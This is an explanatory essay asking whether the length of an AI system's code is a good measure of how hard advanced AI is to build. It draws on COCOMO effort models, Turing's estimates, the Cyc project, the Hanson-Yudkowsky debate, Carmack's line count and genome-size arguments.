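# Is the size of the code base a good measure of how hard advanced AI is to build?

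## What code size and difficulty mean

The size of a code base is the amount of source code that people or AI tools have written for a system, usually measured in lines. Software managers have long used it to estimate how much work a program will take, and people who forecast artificial intelligence have adopted the practice. If a machine with human-level abilities needs a hundred million lines of code, many people will have to write for years, and outsiders will have time to watch them. If a few hundred lines would do, a small group might finish soon after working out what those lines should be. Forecasters have therefore used guesses about code size to estimate when advanced AI will arrive and whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, will be sudden or gradual.

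Code size is harder to use as a measure of difficulty for modern AI systems, because the program that trains a language model can be short while the trained model contains up to trillions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Whether it is a good measure depends on which part of the system is counted and what "difficult" means.

### How developers make a language model

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A language model, which takes in text and produces more text, gets most of its abilities through deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning as a method in which a model learns a task from examples instead of relying on hand-written instructions.

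People write the training code, the part of the code base that defines the model and adjusts it to data. This code sets the architecture, the fixed structure within which learning takes place. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. The architecture contains layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The training code repeatedly feeds the model a piece of text, measures how far the model's prediction was from the text that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. This is nearly all of a language model's content, meaning the knowledge and skill a system holds, whether people wrote it by hand or a machine learned it.

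The loop is only part of the work. Before it starts, developers collect, filter and clean the data, which can take a lot of labour. Pre-training, the long first run of the loop, comes next. Bengio and colleagues report that it lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. After pre-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs. This post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a lot of human effort, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce that effort. Finally, programmers write more ordinary software around the model: a chat interface, filters, and the "scaffolding" that lets the model use tools and carry out plans.

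A line count covers the training code and the software around the model. It covers data work only where somebody wrote a program to do it, and it leaves out the weights and the compute.

### Four senses of difficulty

"Hard to build" can mean that a system requires a lot of labour, money, calendar time or insight. Labour is the work people must do, which managers count in person-months. The money includes the cost of chips and electricity. Calendar time is the wait before the system runs, and insight is knowing what to write in the first place.

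An AI system can become harder to build without its code getting longer. Suppose a programmer changes the number of layers in a model from 10 to 100 by editing one setting in the training program. The edit adds a single zero and no new lines, but each training example now needs roughly ten times the arithmetic, which makes training more expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised labour as well as compute.

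Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. This reduction over time is called algorithmic progress and, as researchers usually measure it, includes gains from better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, relative to a base year. A laboratory with ten times the compute of the base year and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute, and some of that efficiency may have come from changing a few lines of code.

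Calendar time doesn't depend only on labour. A training run that takes two months on a given set of chips takes that long no matter how many programmers are waiting for it. Labour has also become harder to estimate from the amount of code, because AI tools now write some of it. The relevant measure of their effect is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's total useful output. A tool that doubles the lines a researcher writes in a week could leave uplift well below two if writing code was not what limited the work.

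Insight is the hardest of the four to measure. Someone can type in a 300-line program from a printout in an afternoon, but someone who has to discover the program may need years, or may never find it. The finished program has the same number of lines either way, so the line count can't show how much insight it required.

### Architecture size and content size

Issa Rice, in a question on the forum LessWrong, proposed measuring both the written and the learned parts of an AI system in bits. *Architecture size* is the size of the source code, and *content size* is the space needed to store the learned model, meaning all its weights. (Rice's "architecture" is broader than the usual term because it includes all the source code, not just the structure of the model.) Rice also wanted to compare the information humans inherit with the information in a typical adult brain, and hoped that the sizes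 would help in arguments about takeoff.

For example, a training program with 300 lines of 40 characters each, at 8 bits per character, would have an architecture size of 96,000 bits. If it trained a model with one billion 16-bit weights, the content size would be 16 billion bits, more than 150,000 times as large.

The replies to Rice raised several difficulties. One was how to separate content from architecture. For example, if a program uses one data structure suited to task X and a different one suited to task Y, these could be two pieces of content or two pieces of architecture. Rice agreed that the split did not seem clean and had seen no clear definition of it. Another difficulty was whether to count libraries, the ready-made code that a training program calls. A short script may leave most of its work to a library many times its length. Rice was unsure whether to include the library,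 since counting it makes the program look large, but leaving it out makes it look as if the programmer had started from nothing.

The size of a trained network's file is also only an upper limit on the information in the model, because engineers can often shrink the network tenfold with little loss of performance, and sometimes a hundredfold if they accept lower accuracy. A stricter measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object. It excludes redundant bits in stored weights and in source code, where long variable names and comments take up space without changing what the program does. However, no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so people who want a number use file size instead.

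One reply went further and doubted that content size had any bearing on the matter, because the machine learns the weights automatically. It held that the better question is how many programmer-hours go into giving a system knowledge and abilities for particular subjects. That seems right for labour but less convincing for money, since a model with more weights generally costs more to train and run. When the architecture and content sizes differ by a factor of a hundred thousand, moving a few data structures across the untidy boundary between them changes little. The libraries are a more serious worry, because they can change the architecture size itself by orders of magnitude.

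### Where lines of code predict effort

Counting lines did not become popular for no reason. In 1976 a division manager at TRW, an American aerospace company, complained to the software engineer Barry Boehm that he had just signed proposals for software costing over $50 million, and that nobody could tell him why the figure was $50 million and not $30 million or $100 million. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, a paper with Boehm among its authors, tell the story as the origin of COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Boehm published in 1981. Its basic formula for simple projects is

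$$E = 2.4 \times L^{1.05}$$

where $E$ is effort in person-months and $L$ is the length of the program in thousands of lines.

For 300 lines, $L$ is 0.3, and the formula gives about 0.7 person-months, or three weeks of one person's time. For 10,000 lines it gives about 27 person-months. Because the exponent is a little above 1, effort grows slightly faster than length, and twice the lines take 2.07 times the work. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, attribute effects like this to problems that are worse on large projects, such as rework caused by poor early design and difficulty getting people to work well together. Even this old model separates labour from calendar time, which it calculates from effort as $2.5 \times E^{0.38}$ months. A project of 27 person-months would take just under nine months, with about three people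 at work on average.

How well does it work? Menzies and colleagues took four collections of projects dating from 1970 to 2010, set aside one project at a time, and predicted its effort from what was known about the others. They scored the errors so that 0 is a perfect prediction and 100 is no better than picking the effort of some past project at random. Their crudest method looked up the past projects closest in length and used their effort as the guess. Its median error ran from 14 to 75 depending on the collection. Line counts carry real information, then. But the 2000 version of COCOMO, which adds 22 ratings for matters such as the skill of the programmers and the reliability the product needs, had median errors of 3 to 37, and it was clearly better than lines alone on three of the four collections. (One of those three had supplied data for that version, which flatters it.)

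The paper also calculates how much the model's effort estimate can vary between programs of the same length. A project with the worst rating on every other factor can take about $856 \times L^{0.25}$ times as much effort as one with the best ratings, where $L$ is the length in thousands of lines. For a program of 10,000 lines, that is roughly 1,500 times. Hardly any real project is at either extreme, so the usual spread is far smaller. Still, although line count is the model's main input, the other factors combined can affect the estimate more than line count does.

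A very short program raises a further problem. Sullivan and Darabond (1986), in *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, a thesis by two US naval officers, note that Boehm calibrated the formulas only for programs of 2,000 to 512,000 lines. The figure of 0.7 person-months for 300 lines is an extrapolation. How shaky it is becomes plain from a second look at Boehm's data on 63 projects in The Shape of Code's *COCOMO* (2016), a post on a blog about software measurement, which found a very different curve for the simple projects. The three formulas give these efforts in person-months:

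| Formula for simple projects | 300 lines | 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm's original, $2.4 \times L^{1.05}$ | 0.7 | 27 |
| Refit to all the data, $8.2 \times L^{0.6}$ | 4.0 | 33 |
| Refit without outliers, $5.5 \times L^{0.7}$ | 2.4 | 28 |

They nearly agree at 10,000 lines but differ by a factor of almost six at 300. The post concludes that COCOMO deserves no serious attention, whereas Menzies and colleagues strongly recommend it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the basic formula and the later version with its 22 ratings are different tools. Sullivan and Darabond report that, by Boehm's own figures, the basic formula came within a factor of two of the true effort only 60% of the time, even on the projects he had used to calibrate it.

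A bigger problem for AI than the statistics is that Boehm fitted his curve to finished projects, whose builders had known what to write or had worked it out along the way. A team that never discovered how to solve its problem left no final line count, so it could not be included. The estimates also exclude requirements analysis, the stage at which people settle what the program must do. The 2.4 and the 1.05 apply to projects that Boehm classed as simple, which have minimal need for new architectures or algorithms. For projects that demand much innovation under tight constraints, he used $3.6 \times L^{1.20}$, which gives 57 person-months for 10,000 lines. Innovation of the kind in his sample therefore roughly doubled the work, a small increase compared with the decades that an open scientific problem can take.

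Using such a formula before a program is written also requires guessing the program's length. The Shape of Code's *another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) points out that the models were built from actual line counts, but people use them with estimated ones. This was less of a problem until about the early 1990s, because different teams kept writing much the same programs from scratch for incompatible computers, and a manager could often ask someone who had already done the job how long the code was. Sullivan and Darabond similarly report that size predictions in their time had been off by as much as a factor of three, but were more accurate when a team was converting an existing program to another language. No one has built a human-level AI, so there is no finished program to base an estimate on.

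Boehm and Valerdi write that by 1995 the assumptions of the 1981 model were becoming obsolete, including that developers follow a fixed sequence of steps and only occasionally reuse old code. Reuse matters for AI because a short training program typically relies on large libraries that other people wrote.

### Lines as a cost

The best-known complaint about line counts is in Edsger Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), which attacks the custom of measuring programmers by the number of lines they produce in a month. The custom rewards padded code, but his deeper objection was that the industry counted an expense as output. He argued that lines are "lines spent" and not "lines produced". A customer wants a program that does the job, and if two programs do it equally well, the one with fewer lines has cost less to obtain and leaves less code to read and repair.

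COCOMO does not really conflict with this, since it also treats length as a source of cost. But it is a mistake to treat the length of one program as a property of the problem it solves, because teams working from the same specification write programs of different lengths. In one experiment, seven teams built the same small product, and their programs ranged from about 1,500 to about 4,600 lines. A finished code base therefore gives an upper bound on how much code the task needs. The minimum may be far lower, and a later team that understands the problem better may get much closer to it.

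In the same talk, Dijkstra also argued that small changes to a program can have large effects, which matters particularly for short programs. With most machines, a small adjustment has a small effect, just as a violinist whose finger slips a little plays a little out of tune. But changing a single bit can alter everything a program does, and Dijkstra held that no meaningful measure of distance between programs would make small changes correspond to small effects. Two 300-line training programs may differ in only three lines, yet one may learn while the other does not.

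## The view that building AI takes a great deal of written code

Long before language models, many people who thought about machine intelligence expected an intelligent program to be enormous. They reasoned that a capable mind knows a great deal, that a machine will know only what people put into it, and that putting in that much knowledge takes years. The British mathematician Alan Turing put numbers to this argument in 1950, and the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent nearly forty years acting on it.

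### Turing's billion digits

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated how much storage a machine would need to do well in the imitation game, where it tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, and thought that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if the game required more than $10^9$ digits, at least against a blind opponent. By his figures, that is half the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

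Hardware did not worry him much. Storage of $10^7$ digits was already practicable, and the machine parts that corresponded to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. That left the programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

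Turing's estimate works only if all sixty workers write code every day of the year. At 250 days a year, they would write 750 million digits in fifty years and need about 67 years to write the full billion. Turing also made the estimate conditional on none of their work being thrown away.

Turing's figure of 3,000 person-years is less odd than it looks. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, $10^9$ bits is about 3.1 million lines. For a program of that length, the COCOMO formula for simple projects gives roughly 930 person-years, and the formula for highly innovative projects gives about 4,700. Turing's figure falls between the two partly by luck, because the program is far longer than any that Boehm used for calibration, and because Turing was counting digits in a machine's store, not source text.

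The calculation's weak point is its assumption that people must write as much as a mind needs to store. Turing dropped that assumption at once, saying that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take as much work as teaching a human child.

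Somebody still had to find the right child program. Turing expected the first attempt to fall short and compared the search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought the search should be faster than evolution because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and pick a change likely to fix it. He also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly, because the amount of information reaching the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher would need a language as well. He taught one such machine a few things himself, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

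Turing left open how much to build into the child machine at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its store. Lenat built something close to the logical version, and his team wrote the propositions by hand.

### Cyc

Lenat had already written programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001) describes the Automated Mathematician, which started with 78 basic concepts and 243 rules of thumb for finding new ones. After finding multiplication, it searched for the inverse operation and found division. Eventually it fell back on elementary arithmetic and halted with a warning that no task on its list had a high enough priority. Its successor, Eurisko, won a national war-game tournament two years running by exploiting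 loopholes in the rules, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that such programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, adds that a machine that could read would soon pick up knowledge, but reading already requires knowledge. To tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", a reader has to know how big boxes and pens are. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. Learning also requires prior knowledge, because people learn at the edge of what they already know. He saw no way around this except to "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms by hand, so that from the mid-1990s the machine could gather the rest through reading and learning. He and Mary Shepherd began work on Cyc in 1984, thinking they had little chance of success.

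The axioms record things that encyclopedias leave out, such as that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The axioms include:

- People love their children, and a daughter is one of their children.
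- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines axioms until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the chain of steps as its explanation. Since each axiom holds only by default, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

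Cyc grew as follows:

| Year | Effort so far (person-years) | Assertions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | about 1 million | Lenat |
| 2001 | 500 | 1.4 million | Hiltzik |
| 2023 | 2,000 | tens of millions | Lenat and Marcus |

In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the final size at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million. If that is right, the team added about 1,000 assertions per person-year between 1995 and 2001 and about 19,000 per person-year afterwards. People rarely become nineteen times faster at careful work, so it is more likely that the company changed what it counted or that the assertions became easier to write, as they would when a client's business rules already exist on paper.

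Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and writing a separate rule for each pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons, would have taken about a million rules. His team instead wrote one general rule, that occupations are mostly separate, and about a thousand more saying which occupations are kinds of others. The same knowledge can therefore take about a thousand rules or about a million. Lenat's forecasts support this. His first published plan, in 1985, allowed about 150 person-years for the initial encoding. A year later he estimated that finishing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. His revised estimate of the labour was close to what the project eventually took, but his estimate of the number of rules was too low by a factor of sixty or more.

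Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because the work lost coherence and the reporting chains grew longer. Adding axioms to Cyc also required more program code to use them. Cyc's general method of proof was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. They relied instead on specialised reasoning modules, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to over 1,100 by 2023.

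The results were useful but narrow. Hiltzik reports a 1998 Pentagon test in which Cyc and a dozen other systems answered strategic questions about 300 pages of material. According to Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, it outscored all the others combined. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who tried the system, was impressed by how it flagged inconsistencies between databases, but when he asked "Can people run?" it got lost searching its own stored knowledge. Cycorp later told him it had fixed the fault. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged possible insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for Cyc's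 help.

The machine never reached the stage where it would take over its own education. In 2023, almost three decades after Lenat had expected that stage to begin, people were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it. Lenat died that year. Cycorp had withdrawn OpenCyc, the free public version of Cyc, in 2017, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a proprietary system that met a lukewarm reception outside the company, possibly because it was closed. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. The original target was a million axioms, and tens of millions were not enough. It is therefore becoming hard to test the defence that Cyc never reached the critical mass of knowledge it needed.

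### Hanson's case for content

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended Cyc in "I Heart Cyc", a post from his 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought the core of AI would be a short program. Hanson accepted Lenat's lesson from Eurisko, that researchers overrate architecture and that "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". He thought earlier researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch and should have pooled their work in larger knowledge bases. He also quoted a 1993 statement by Lenat and his colleague R. Guha that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet". Lenat and Guha said their team had written program code only when new content forced them to.

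If capability comes mostly from accumulated content, each addition helps a little and no single clever design gets far ahead of the rest. Much of the content is specific to one field, so builders can specialise and trade what they have made. Hanson inferred that a sudden takeoff driven by better architecture was less plausible. He also saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon, because Cyc held such a small fraction of common sense.

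He knew that critics objected to Cyc's logic-like representations and its secrecy, among other things, but thought any project of that size would attract such complaints. He also made two testable predictions. If knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI builders should want to import Cyc's, and machines able to use Cyc's orderly database should be feasible well before machines able to use ordinary human writing. One commenter asked whether the other side really pictured an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is more or less what developers of language models later did.

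### Allen's complexity brake and Lanier's brittle software

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and, according to Hiltzik, an investor in Cyc, wrote an article with Mark Greaves in 2011 answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected accelerating technology to bring on the "singularity", a merging of mind and machine, by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware is not enough without the right software, and that to get that software people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create an equivalent from scratch. They thought detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. Understanding the brain's structure, they wrote, "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

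The complexity brake concerns insight more than labour, since extra programmers cannot help when nobody knows what to write. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Language models have since supported the objection, because engineers built them without a detailed account of how the brain works, or of how the finished models do. Turing had expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The complexity brake may describe neuroscience correctly and still not slow down people who train a system instead of designing its contents.

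Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, complained in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that forecasters extrapolate from the steady improvement of chips when programs have not improved to match. Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and he saw no evidence that humans could. His main reason was that software is brittle, or as he put it, "Software breaks before it bends". As a program grows, old code dominates it, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between parts written for different purposes. For example, a program that indexed the files on his laptop had once taken about an hour, but ten years later it had to run overnight on a far faster machine with a far bigger disk.

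In *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, Cadenhead reports Lanier's belief that nobody would ever write a program of more than 30 million lines without giving up old assumptions about how computers work, such as the idea of a file. Turing's imagined program of a billion digits would be a tenth of that length, so it was within reach even by Lanier's limit. COCOMO's exponents already assume that effort grows somewhat faster than program size. Lanier believes the effect is much stronger, but he doesn't measure how fast the effort grows.

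In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), the programmer and writer Eric Raymond disputed the contrast between software and living things. He argued that no one who has seen what a single mutation in certain genes does to a fruit fly will think that biology changes smoothly. Lanier had partly conceded this in 2000, when he wondered whether evolution is so slow because nature has its own software crisis. If both are right, brittleness makes complex systems slow to improve but does not stop them from developing, since evolution still produced brains.

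Lanier also considered whether a neural network running on an old operating system could grow large and fast enough to rewrite that system. He doubted it because, in every example he knew, a layer that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Trained networks are an exception to his rule. A few months of training can turn random weights into a model that translates, writes programs and answers questions about law, while the training code stays nearly the same. Weights also tolerate damage better than ordinary code does. A network often still works after tenfold compression, but a programmer who deleted nine-tenths of an ordinary program would not expect it to run.

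### What learning from data changes

The argument common to most of these writers has three premises:

1. A capable mind needs a great deal of content.
2. People must write that content.
3. Writing is slow, and adding writers does not speed it up in proportion.

If all three claims hold, building advanced AI takes a vast amount of labour, and the size of the code base is a fair guide to how much. Learning from data removes the need for people to write the content, but the content is still large. A model with only a billion 16-bit weights takes up sixteen times the storage that Turing thought the imitation game required. The largest models are far bigger and, even after a generous allowance for redundancy, hold far more than Cyc does. Writing remains slow, but that matters only for the part that people still write.

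Turing and Lenat both expected machines to learn some of what they needed, but they differed over how much people must write before learning can take over. Turing hoped a small child program would be enough. Lenat thought people would have to write a large amount by hand first, because he believed that statistics could not sort out sentences like the ones about boxes and pens. Language models that learned by predicting text now handle such sentences routinely, so his estimate was far too high for a developer with today's data and chips. He had neither in 1984, and writing axioms by hand was a more reasonable choice then than it looks now.

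Lenat and Marcus defend a narrower role for written knowledge. They point out that ChatGPT in 2023 could state that Romeo kills himself and then claim there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. It also gave a doctor a reference to a journal article that did not exist. They propose joining language models to a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. The Romeo example is out of date, since current models answer such questions easily. The point about tracing facts to their sources holds up better, but it is a reason to write knowledge down to make AI more trustworthy, and models have become highly capable without it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus likewise does not expect anyone to use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, though he thinks its goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still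 matters.

Hanson has continued to compare minds with software since large language models appeared. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists an interview in which he discusses how human brains compare with language models and legacy software, and what it would take for AI to affect the economy significantly. The comparison with legacy software fits his older view well, because the value of such software lies in what many people have added over the years. His 2008 predictions have held up less well. The leading developers did not build their models on Cyc's knowledge base, and machines learned to use ordinary human writing without first learning to use Cyc.

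## The view that the core of AI is a short program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, thought Cyc was a dead end. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he granted that Cyc might really understand the word "four", but thought it knew nothing about the real world. He believed that a machine needs a good method of learning far more than a stock of knowledge, and that a short program could contain that method. In his view, once a few people had worked out how to write the program, the machine could collect knowledge for itself.

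### A handful of missing insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011), in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, debated the question again in front of an audience at a trading firm. Yudkowsky guessed that AI still needed about ten insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, which gave researchers a compact mathematics for reasoning about cause and effect. "Definitely not one," he said. "Not a thousand." He based the guess on comparing what cognitive scientists seemed to understand with what they didn't, and admitted that it was one of his more intuitive claims.

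Hanson answered that minds are like cities. Someone could lay out a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from the many people in it doing many specific things. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, and that the five million years since the two lines split are too short for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees don't outperform people in any branch of science. He concluded that a small change in design had made an enormous difference to what a brain could learn.

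Hanson granted that something had happened, attributed it to the ability to pass on culture, and asked how many more such changes remained to be found. That is a good question about a machine in a basement that outgrows the rest of the world. It matters less for a machine that only has to match people, because the one change that humans already went through would be enough.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, gave Yudkowsky a new argument. Earlier versions used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned by playing against itself without any human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky stressed that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and ended up with a simpler and stronger player. This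 counts against Hanson's view that content matters most. But Go suits the method unusually well because the rules are short, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can generate as many games as the training needs. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system. Developers of the leading general-purpose models have since taken the opposite approach, starting from an enormous amount of human writing.

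### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, estimated the length of such a program in a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*. He said that the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". One person could conceivably write that much, he said, but could not write a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He also thought that early versions of them were probably in old papers, some by researchers who had tried good ideas on networks far too small to show how well they worked.

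COCOMO's formula for simple projects gives roughly two to twelve years for one person to write a program of 10,000 to 50,000 lines, so his claim about labour is plausible if the program is that short. But the counts of "fewer than six" and "about ten" insights are guesses at how many ideas nobody has thought of yet, and even a correct count would not show how long each one will take to find.

Carmack's program would also need a lot besides code. He expected it to run on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and to learn from data that everyone already has. The first version might resemble a toddler with severe learning difficulties. Engineers and specialists in child development would then teach it, going back to an earlier copy whenever a lesson failed. Carmack did not believe in a fast takeoff, while Yudkowsky did, even though their estimates of how many insights are missing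 differ only by a factor of about two. Someone can therefore believe that the code is short without believing in a sudden takeoff.

Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, passed Carmack's remark on to a discussion group, where a member, Telmo Menezes, replied that a few lines of Python draw on decades of other programmers' work. He asked how many lines there were in the kernel of the Linux operating system. As with libraries, Carmack's figure makes sense as an estimate of the code left to write, since nobody building AGI today has to write Linux first, but it is far too low as a measure of all the code such a system would depend on.

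### The genome as an upper limit

The main evidence for a compact core is that nature seems to have one already. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four possible letters, and choosing one of four takes two bits, so the whole genome comes to

$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2}{8} \approx 775 \text{ million bytes}$$

or 775 megabytes. An adult brain can hold far more than that. *evolution could encode the brain in dna* counts roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allows each one 4 bits for its strength and 4 for the choice of cells it joins. That makes $10^{14}$ bytes, about 130,000 times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Alexei Koulakov, whom Diamond quotes, reaches a similar result for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He puts its capacity at 280 terabytes, which would require the genome to compress it 400,000-fold.

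For a very small brain, the genome could list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, so a table showing which cell connects to which has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome has room for 200 million bits. The human genome is only about thirty times as large as the worm's, but a human brain has some 86 billion nerve cells, so a list of their connections would not fit. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, and those rules take up at most 775 megabytes.

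Most of the genome's capacity probably has nothing to do with the brain. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) estimates that 10–15% of the genome is informative, which leaves 75 to 115 megabytes for the whole body. Yudkowsky estimated in 2011 that at least 90% was junk, and called the brain less complicated than Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, instead uses the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, which amount to about 125 million base pairs, or 31 megabytes. That figure leaves out the DNA the two species share, though, and a chimpanzee's brain is already remarkable.

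The lowest estimates are in kilobytes. In *Information content of human intelligence and life*, Smith (2006) estimated the blueprint for a human intelligence at 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on which of two extreme models is right, from an argument about the proteins in human cells. He proposed four times those figures as a safe upper limit. The two estimates differ by a factor of about thirteen, so the method is imprecise, but even the larger limit is only about 320 kilobytes.

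### Byrnes and the uniform cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks most of human intelligence comes from one learning method repeated across the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, which start with random connections and learn from there. If he is right, the genome has to describe the unit only once, plus whatever differs from region to region.

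He also made a "wild guess", with very low confidence, that the addition would take a few kilobytes. It would list which regions connect to which and the settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning easily. The guess leaves out the learning method itself, which the programmer is assumed to know already, and functions outside the cortex, such as whatever makes infants pay attention to speech.

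Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, gives more weight to innate structure. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the biology institute where he and Koulakov work, he says that animals depend on structures encoded in their DNA. Humans spend far longer learning than other animals, but he thinks they pick up language so readily because some of their circuits are "primed and ready" for it. If so, a few kilobytes is probably too low an estimate. The objection doesn't affect the larger limit, because the innate structures also have to fit in the genome.

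The estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | All inherited DNA | 775 MB |
| *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* | Informative DNA, whole body | 75–115 MB |
| Neural Networks and Deep Learning | Human–chimpanzee differences | 31 MB |
| Carmack, at 40 characters a line | A complete AGI program | about 0.4–4 MB |
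| Smith | Blueprint for human intelligence | 6 or 81 KB |
| Byrnes | Regional wiring and settings of the cortex | a few KB |

### Objections to the genome argument

In 2010 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes, that about half of this concerned the brain, and that 25 megabytes was equivalent to a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied on his blog that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. Myers argued that the genome is a collection of molecular tools with rules for when to use them, not a plan of a brain, and that the brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He said that deriving a brain from the DNA sequence would require working out how the proteins fold and how they all interact. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its DNA. He had been estimating the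 amount of design information, and he expected researchers to learn the design by studying brains.

They were partly talking past each other, because the length of a description depends on what reads it. The genome is short for a cell, which already has the machinery to turn DNA into proteins. Let $K_{\text{cell}}$ be the length of the shortest description from which a cell can grow a brain, and $K_{\text{computer}}$ the length of the shortest program that would give a computer the same design. Then

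$$K_{\text{computer}} \le K_{\text{cell}} + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that simulates the cell and its chemistry. Nobody knows how large $c$ is. The genome itself specifies much of the cell's machinery, and the laws of chemistry are short to write down, so $c$ may be modest, although running the simulation would take an absurd amount of computing. A developer who wanted only the brain's learning method would not need to simulate a cell at all.

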